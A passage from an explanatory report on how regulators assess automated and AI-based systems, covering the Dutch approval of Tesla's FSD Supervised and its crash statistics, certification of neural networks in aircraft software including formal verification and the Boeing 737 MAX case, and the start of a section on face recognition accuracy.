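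The European Commission must authorise approval for the whole EU, following a vote by member states in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 55% of the states, or 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. If the Commission refuses, RDW must revoke its provisional approval six months later.

A yes vote would oblige the Commission, under Article 40, to start adapting the rules themselves. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, criticises a closed-door committee for considering hands-off driving in cities on the strength of one national approval.

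### What RDW tested

RDW spent more than 18 months on the application and described its evidence in June 2026, after questions in the Dutch parliament. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs of their own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe.

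Those 1.8 million km cannot all come from the 3,000 hours, since that would require an average speed of 600 km/h. Tesla's own test fleet presumably drove most of the distance. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and whether they were complete, verifiable and accurate. It also says its data experts independently reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The analysis compared test vehicles running FSD Supervised with recent Teslas without it.

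RDW concluded that the system met the requirements, but it has not published the number of runs the system passed or the size of any difference between the two groups of cars. Without the number of failures, outsiders cannot work out what the 1,000 runs prove. Tesla has released some results from its own scenario tests. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the company ran more than 230,000 of these tests in six European cities, with pass rates from 98.2% in Barcelona to 99.5% in Rome and Paris. A failure rate of 0.5% to 1.8% would be acceptable only if the failures were minor or the driver reliably caught them.

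RDW has also weakened its safety claim. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said the system was "at least as safe as" them, without explaining the change. The later claim is closer to the equivalence that Article 39 requires. Neither claim matches the comparison RDW described, which was with a Tesla without FSD Supervised, not with another company's assistance system.

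Both statements attribute the system's safety to strict monitoring of the driver. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns an inattentive driver and eventually disables the system for a while. Owners must also pass a tutorial and a quiz before first using the system, according to Popa (2026) in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

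The 43 drivers in Popa's title are Tesla owners shown asleep or otherwise distracted in videos that NBC News found. Some had defeated the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves in front of the camera. The videos don't show how common this is, and RDW warns against comparing the American and European versions of the software. Still, a thousand runs by professional testers are poor evidence of how ordinary owners behave after six months of uneventful driving. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked how RDW had assessed overreliance and misuse over days, weeks and months, but RDW's June explanation does not address this.

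### How many kilometres would be enough?

Measuring deaths directly would require a very long test drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how long it would have to be for self-driving cars. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

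The same calculation for the EU needs a death rate per kilometre. Alvarez cites the European Commission's count of 19,400 road deaths in 2025. Some member states do not measure the distance people drive, so any EU-wide rate is an estimate. If motor traffic is roughly 3.3 trillion km a year, the rate is about 6 deaths per billion km.

If nobody died in either the 1.8 million km RDW examined before approval or the 24 million km Dutch owners had driven by mid-June, the rule of three from the first section gives the highest death rate compatible with each record at 95% confidence.

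| Distance without a death | Upper limit, deaths per billion km | Compared with the EU rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km (before approval) | 1,670 | about 280 times |
| 24 million km (Dutch owners, to mid-June 2026) | 125 | about 21 times |
| 500 million km | 6 | equal |

The evidence before approval therefore could not rule out a system hundreds of times deadlier than ordinary driving. Nobody seriously thinks FSD Supervised is that dangerous, but confidence in its safety has to rest on other grounds, such as the track tests and the driver's supervision. The 24 million km add little evidence on this point. At the EU's average rate, that distance would produce about 0.14 deaths, so a fleet of average safety would have no deaths about 87% of the time, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have none about 24% of the time. The conclusion would be the same if the true EU rate were 5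 or 8 deaths per billion km.

Even 500 million km would only allow a comparison with the EU average, which is a fairly low bar because it includes motorcycles, old cars without modern safety equipment and drunk drivers. A new Tesla with an attentive driver should do much better, and showing that the system improves on that combination would take several times the distance. The record would also cover the software and the supervising driver together, so it would not show how safe the car would be if the driver stopped paying attention.

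By late August 2026, according to Alvarez, owners were driving about 1 million km a day and had covered 102 million km in five countries. At that pace they would reach 500 million km around September 2027. However, the software changes over that time, and kilometres driven on one model are weaker evidence about another. RDW approved version 2026.3.6, and The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Tesla was preparing a version with a model ten times the size.

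### "Without any relevant incidents"

RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven the 24 million km "without any relevant incidents". It has not publicly defined the phrase, and it did not mention deaths or injuries in its statement. Its approvals manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, came closest to defining the phrase in November, when he said there had been no relevant incident in which RDW had to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). TecStudio notes that this does not mean there were no incidents.

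Tesla's figures for 10 April to 5 June show three collisions in the Netherlands over 23.6 million km, almost the same distance as in RDW's statement. So at least some collisions do not count as "relevant", perhaps because they were minor or because the other driver was at fault. RDW told Reuters it could not immediately confirm Tesla's numbers (Sterling, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). For now, RDW is monitoring the fleet more closely than usual by requiring Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate further or impose measures on the company.

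Collisions are far more common than deaths, so they give useful evidence sooner. All three Dutch collisions happened off the motorway, in 7.0 million km of driving. *Netherlands* (Alvarez, 2026) gives Tesla's figure for manual driving on such roads as 109 collisions in 152.9 million km. At that rate, 7.0 million km would produce about five collisions. A system no safer than manual driving would have three or fewer about 27% of the time, so the 1.6-fold improvement that Tesla reported could easily be due to chance.

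The figures to late August are stronger.

| Road | FSD Supervised | Manual driving | Ratio of collision rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 5.2 |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 2.8 |
| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 |

Chance no longer plausibly explains the whole difference. Tesla's headline figure of 4.1 times fewer crashes is too high, though, because it mixes two kinds of road. Motorways are safer per kilometre, and they made up 64% of the distance driven with FSD Supervised but 45% of the distance driven manually. With the same mix of roads for both, the ratio falls to between 3.1 and 3.4.

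Other differences are harder to remove. Owners decide when to switch the system on, and may drive themselves in bad weather or on awkward streets. They can also take over when trouble starts. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD Supervised if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, which includes collisions that follow a late takeover but leaves out those that follow an earlier one.

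Tesla also counts only collisions that set off an airbag or change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h. A two-tonne car that hits a cyclist at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact itself. Such a crash could kill the cyclist and still fall below the threshold, which is a serious gap in a country with as many bicycles as the Netherlands. Tesla's data suggest that supervised driving with the system has fewer ordinary collisions than manual driving, but they do not measure deaths.

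### Tesla's statistics and the confidential file

Two Reuters investigations questioned what Tesla had told regulators. The first, in June 2026, concerned figures that the company had presented in Sweden and the Netherlands. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Reuters found several invalid comparisons behind the claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to one slide, cars running FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver. Researchers called the presentation misleading marketing.

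The second, available as Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), came in October and covered Tesla's European research. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the company's methods for Reuters. Tesla had compared cars driven by its own professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners, so a difference could reflect the drivers instead of the software. The engineers had also driven too little for a comparison of crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking, rapid acceleration, honking and infrequent use of turn signals.

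According to the researchers, hard braking can be a reasonable proxy for danger, although its link to crash rates is not well established. Honking and indicator use are poor proxies. A car could go a year without braking hard and then fail to detect a stopped lorry. All seven researchers said the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). It has been less clear about how it used Tesla's data. It told Reuters that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla and based its decisions "solely on an independent, comprehensive assessment". In its own explanation, RDW describes using Tesla's data after validating them, and says only that it did not rely solely on the manufacturer. The two statements are consistent if "independent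 assessment" includes checking Tesla's figures, but they mean that Tesla's data formed part of the case for approval. The American comparisons on the slides may have played no role.

Reuters also obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators. Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's review less intensive and pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of testing. RDW staff replied in a conciliatory tone, referring to "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts in autonomous vehicle regulation told Reuters that the exchanges raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. RDW declined to discuss the emails, but said that contact with a manufacturer is routine and "does not compromise the independence or thoroughness of our assessment".

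Close contact between manufacturers and regulators is normal, and IDx had it with the FDA. But IDx published its trial, so others could see where the evidence was weak. According to Popa, the RDW file has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024. RDW replies that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval and that it discloses as much as the law allows.

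In April, ETSC asked RDW to publish its evidence of a safety benefit and of how well the driver monitoring works. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, and how RDW had dealt with two American investigations, one into cameras failing in glare and one into cars running red lights. RDW answered some of these questions in general terms in its June explanation. The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause the approval but said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament, according to Dutch News' *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

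The secrecy matters more because other countries depend on the same file. Popa reports that the first five states to follow the Netherlands accepted the Dutch certificate without tests of their own. Finland was more cautious. Its transport agency, Traficom, views the system positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But in June the agency was still examining what happens when the system makes a sudden mistake on a slippery road, and how it overtakes where bends and hills block the view.

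### The speed setting and the EU vote

The most contested feature was a setting that let the driver choose how far the car could exceed the speed limit, up to 50%. On a 50 km/h street, the car could therefore drive at 75 km/h, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. Tesla argued that the car might misread a limit and drive too slowly, and that keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it. Traficom acknowledged these reasons but noted that the setting also enables deliberate speeding.

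Germany's transport ministry and Tesla reached a political agreement in September to limit the speed margin to 10% (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Tesla also offered to change the system's name, which the ministry considered misleading. On 3 November, RDW approved the cut from 50% to 10% at Tesla's request (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

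The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that RDW saw no need to amend the original approval and informed the nine other states that had by then accepted it. Later in November, RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, as San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*.

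On a 50 km/h street, the maximum is now 55 km/h, provided the car reads the limit correctly. If it mistakes the street for an 80 km/h road, the setting allows 88 km/h. The change is a clear improvement, but it raises a question about the original decision, because RDW had approved the 50% setting as part of a system it called safer than its rivals, and the figure came down only after other governments objected.

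The EU committee has discussed the application at two meetings without voting, and the expected date of the vote has moved from October to December. At its next meeting, on 15 December 2026, the states will examine the Dutch request "with possible vote", according to the draft agenda reported by Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), from 1 December, also describes a vote that day as only a possibility. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission wants further safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval.

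By late November, twelve countries with about 28.7% of the EU's population had approved the system. Germany's support would raise that share to roughly 47%, but Tesla would still need the support of other large countries. France rejected the system in its earlier form in July, and Sweden has also objected to the speeding.

### Who is responsible for a crash?

Under the Dutch approval, the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". The driver is therefore the one who can be fined for speeding or prosecuted for dangerous driving. Dutch law also makes a car's owner liable, in most cases, for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, and the owner's insurer usually pays. An injured person could also claim against Tesla, but would have to show that the product was defective.

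This arrangement assumes that the driver can step in. Traficom describes the driver's supervision as the system's main way of managing risk, but doubts whether that supervision always works. The system sometimes reacts faster than a person can, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grasp it, and it may already be turning. At 100 km/h, the car travels another 28 metres for each second of delay. The law therefore holds drivers responsible for some errors they may have had little chance to correct.

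The United Kingdom has a different rule for cars that need no supervision. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for things like insurance, and must take over when the car signals them to do so with enough warning.

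The company must keep the vehicle up to standard or face fines or the loss of its authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to prove a software defect. The government aims to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

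FSD Supervised would not qualify, because it needs a driver who always watches the road. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. The Act's safety principle is stricter than Article 39's test of equivalence with existing rules. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who are counted in the average death rate.

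In the United States, courts often decide the manufacturer's share of the blame after a crash. Benavides v. Tesla concerned Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

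McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

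Tesla could not point to a prior approval in its defence, because no regulator had approved Autopilot before it went on sale. Meeting every federal safety standard does not automatically protect a carmaker from such claims either, because the law behind those standards expressly preserves liability under state law, unlike the Riegel rule for high-risk medical devices. The verdict also shows that a driver's legal duty to supervise does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

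## Aircraft: neural networks, formal proof and delegated checks

Unlike American carmakers, aircraft makers cannot certify their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each design in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. They issue a type certificate, the aircraft equivalent of the Dutch type approval. The certificate covers the software on board, which the agencies assess by a method that assumes a person wrote each piece of code for a stated reason, an assumption that a neural network does not fit.

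### From requirement to code to test

The usual method is DO-178C, a standard that both agencies accept. The developer first works out what a failure of the software could do. This sets the software's level, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, where it would not affect safety. Riskier software must meet more objectives, with 71 at level A and 26 at level D.

Suppose a requirement reads "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up". The developer breaks this into detailed requirements, writes code for each and derives tests from them. An auditor can then trace the requirement to its code and tests, and trace any line of code back to its purpose. The developer also measures how much of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision (here, the height and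 the gear) can change the outcome by itself. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI risk regulation, reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. But DO-178 certification only shows that software meets its requirements. Code that correctly implements a dangerous requirement would also pass, which is roughly what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

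### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Training a network means adjusting thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain the problems this causes for DO-178C. Nobody can interpret the weights, so an auditor cannot link any of them to the 500-foot requirement. Measuring test coverage is also pointless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can achieve 100% coverage and give almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next input.

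Neural networks are difficult to assess because repeating a test successfully provides little evidence about untested inputs. Some accounts attribute the difficulty to randomness instead. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a neural network violates this assumption. This seems wrong for the networks that regulators are considering, because their weights are fixed before the aircraft flies, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that their outputs are neither random nor unpredictable.

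### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach, "learning assurance", moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. One worked example in its 2024 concept paper is a visual landing guidance system. A simple version of such a system might use a network to find the runway in a camera image.

The developer begins by defining the operating conditions, known as the operational design domain. For the landing system, these might include daylight, a minimum visibility, and ranges of runway widths and approach angles. The developer makes no claim about the network's performance outside these conditions.

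The developer then has to show that the data cover those conditions. If five conditions matter and the developer divides each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 combinations. A million images could still miss many of them, because most landings take place in ordinary weather at ordinary airports. The developer also has to check that the images are correctly labelled, and document how they were collected and prepared.

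The developer then trains the network and tests it on data kept separate from the training set. Besides a good score, EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs from the same conditions, and for evidence that small disturbances, such as noise in the image, do not change its output much. EASA funded a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find practical ways to produce such evidence.

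After training, the developer converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not degraded it. Once the network is in service, the operator records data so that the developer can look for declining performance, unexpected behaviour or conditions that differ from those in the original data. A developer that changes the onboard platform must work out which earlier evidence still holds.

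It is uncertain how much confidence this gives, so the agencies have limited the use of neural networks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained before installation, and none in software at levels A or B, the two most critical. The FAA has proceeded case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, on how to show that a small network for suggesting cruising altitudes meets the rules. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

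The FAA has also objected that the industry's draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the installed system meets them. The choice is again between checking the company and checking the product. EASA's approach covers both, but most of its new steps concern the process.

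### The draft rules and explainability

None of this is yet a binding AI rule in Europe. EASA (2026) published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can attach special conditions to individual projects.

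The industry standard is late too. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing it under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only networks that do not learn in flight, at level C or below.

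EASA distinguishes between two audiences for explainability. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information to examine how the network produced a result. Pilots and air traffic controllers need an explanation they can use at the time. The landing system might outline the detected runway on a display so that the pilot can see if it has picked a taxiway. EASA wants the level of explanation to suit the situation, which leaves much to the judgement of the applicant and the assessor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures when a network's inner workings remain obscure, so such a network can still qualify.

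ED-324 will probably add little on explanations for pilots, because its first issue excludes human factors and EASA's concept paper puts such explanations in that category. EUROCAE plans a separate report on human factors, also due at the end of December.

### Proving a property for every input

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that no finite set of tests can establish that a neural network is correct across a large range of inputs. Formal verification can do this for some properties by proving mathematically that they hold for every input in a stated range.

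Take a network with a single neuron:

y = max(0, 2a − b), with a and b each between 0 and 1

The term 2a lies between 0 and 2, and −b lies between −1 and 0, so their sum lies between −1 and 2. Taking the maximum with 0 replaces any negative value with 0, so y lies between 0 and 2. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs. The upper limit is exact, because y = 2 when a = 1 and b = 0.

The function max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and many networks consist of layers of them. Simple ranges become less useful when a network combines the outputs of several neurons. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network adds max(0, x) to max(0, −x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method above gives an upper limit of 2. The real maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. A verifier can find this by splitting the problem into the cases x ≥ 0 and x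 < 0 and bounding each separately.

Each ReLU can require such a split, so a network with n of them can produce up to 2^n cases. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90 cases, too many to check one by one, so practical verification depends on avoiding most of the splits.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice comes from a table listing the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions, speeds and headings. According to Christensen and colleagues, even a heavily reduced version of the table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. An early prototype had 45 networks with about 13,000 parameters each, which would fit in a few megabytes.

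In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verification method on the ACAS Xu networks, each of which had 300 ReLUs. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated range that violates the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. During the search, these values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and the program repairs the violations one at a time, using an extension of the simplex method for solving linear constraints. It splits a neuron into cases only when repairs do not resolve the violation, and many neurons never need splitting.

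Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the networks, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes would not alter the advice. This showed that formal proof could work on a realistic aviation network, although the network was a small prototype.

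### What current tools can verify

Nine years later, the ACAS Xu networks are one of many standard benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 problems based on them, with an average time limit of just under two minutes. Other problems involve image classifiers, power-grid models and object detectors. The largest network has 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

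Those figures describe the problems set, and the tools do not solve all of them. The figures also exaggerate the progress, because the properties can be much narrower than those a developer would like to prove. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer if each pixel of one picture changes by no more than a small amount. A proof for 100 pictures covers only those pictures and slight variations of them. A developer of the landing system would like to prove that it finds every runway in daylight, but nobody has a mathematical description of every image of a runway. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found none that was both scalable and complete (certain to reach an answer eventually).

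The tools can also be wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similarly quick way to check a claimed proof. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers, so results very close to a limit can change with the software or hardware. An AI coding assistant wrote most of vibecheck, the tool in second place, over two months. Under EASA's approach, a tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk if a developer relies on its output without independently verifying it.

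Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoid some of these problems with what they call a safety net. They compare a network's answer with the original table at every grid point, then store corrections for the points it gets wrong. The aircraft looks up the correction if there is one and otherwise uses the network. In two simplified collision-avoidance systems, the best networks were right for at least 97% of the points, and the networks and corrections together matched the table at every point. For the horizontal system, the network and corrections took up almost a thousand times less space than the table.

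This is probably the most convincing way to use a network in such a system, but it only works where a complete table of right answers already exists. The guarantee also covers only the grid points, not the spaces between them. In the horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study.

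### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a network has the property someone wrote down, but that property may be the wrong one. For example, a network that never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close could still advise a turn towards the intruder. If the proof shows that the network agrees with a table, the network will also reproduce any mistakes in the table. The people who choose the properties have to anticipate the dangerous situations, much as people do when writing requirements for ordinary software.

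The proof also depends on the inputs staying within the assumed range. In the one-neuron example, if a faulty sensor reports a = 1.5 when b = 0, then y = 3, even though the proof that y never exceeds 2 is sound. A sensor can also report a false value within the range, and the network then gives the right answer for the reported situation instead of the aircraft's actual one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

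Both problems contributed to two crashes of the 737 MAX, although the software function involved used no AI. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitched too steeply against the airflow. It took that angle from one sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

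In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, required a second measurement (the force on the aircraft) and moved the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the need for the second measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This made a false activation more likely and about four times as strong, so the earlier safety analysis needed to be redone from the start.

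The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The FAA had some information about MCAS, but it was fragmented and spread across separate groups. The US transport department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

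Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf knew about this and did not tell the agency.

Those employees worked under Organization Designation Authorization, a system in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's staff approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. In a 2016 survey of such staff at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The arrangement is practical partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA's acting head also told Congress in 2019 that doing the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees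 and $1.8 billion. But delegation works only if the regulator learns about the decisions that matter, and the FAA often did not learn about such decisions on MCAS.

Indonesian investigators also found fault with a badly calibrated sensor, the airline's maintenance and the crew's response, so delegation was not solely to blame. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work, and to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilot behaviour before delegating certain critical safety assessments.

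### The legal outcome for Boeing

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, it had to pay more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty to the government. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

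The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the two sides made another deal, in which Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor criticised the deal but dismissed the charge in November 2025, which left Boeing without a criminal conviction over the crashes.

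In 2021, Boeing accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian crash, so the remaining civil disputes concerned the amount of compensation. The aircraft's type certificate would not necessarily have protected the company anyway. In Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive (2016), a federal appeals court held that FAA approval of a design does not by itself displace state product-liability law. Aircraft makers therefore lack the broad protection that Riegel gives makers of high-risk medical devices.

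### Why the FAA is hard to sue

The families have much weaker claims against the regulator. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but it exempts decisions that involve discretion, even when officials use that discretion badly. The Supreme Court applied this exemption to aircraft certification in United States v. Varig Airlines (1984).

In 1973 a fire broke out in the rear lavatory of a Varig Boeing 707 approaching Paris. The pilots landed in a field, but smoke and toxic gases killed most of the people on board. The airline and the families argued that the lavatory's waste bin did not meet federal fire rules and that the FAA's predecessor had been negligent in certifying the aircraft.

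The Court ruled unanimously for the government. It reasoned that manufacturers have the duty to make their aircraft comply, and the FAA checks that they have. The FAA could not inspect everything, so it had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work. It had to weigh safety against cost and practicality when deciding how thoroughly to check and where to use its limited staff, and Congress did not want courts to second-guess such choices through damages claims. The exemption also covered the individual employees who decided what to inspect under that policy.

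This protection has a limit. In Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. The FAA currently decides case by case what evidence a neural network in an aircraft needs. A claim that it asked for too little would therefore probably fail, but a claim that it skipped a test required by its own binding rules would have a better chance. Private certifiers do not have this immunity and face different liability rules.

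## Face recognition: accuracy tests across demographic groups

In the United States and the United Kingdom, police face recognition software does not need the kind of approval that regulators give an aircraft design before it flies. Government laboratories measure how often the software makes mistakes but do not certify it, and police forces decide whether and how to use it. The EU's AI Act does provide an assessment route for biometric systems.

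### Verification, search and the threshold

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. One-to-one verification compares a person with a single stored image, as when somebody unlocks a phone. One-to-many search compares a face with every image on a list. Police use search in two main ways. In live recognition, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers to possible matches with a watchlist. In retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and receives a ranked list of candidates from a database.

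A false match pairs two different people, and a missed match fails to pair two images of the same person. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Patrick Grother of NIST, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, points out that a missed match on a phone usually means the owner has to try again, while a false match in a search can put an innocent person on a list for further scrutiny.

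Suppose a live system has a false positive rate of 0.1% per search, and 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past. It will produce about 10 false alerts. If 10 people on the watchlist also walk past and the system recognises nine of them, officers will receive about 19 alerts, and more than half will be wrong.

The rate also depends on the length of the list. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match on a list of N images is

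1 − (1 − p)^N

When the chance of a false alert for each passer-by is small, it is close to N × p, the number of people on the watchlist times the false match rate per comparison. A list ten times as long therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts. A false match rate of 0.003% per comparison may be good enough for unlocking a phone, but with a watchlist of 10,000 people it would produce a false alert for about 26% of passers-by.

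### What the American tests measure

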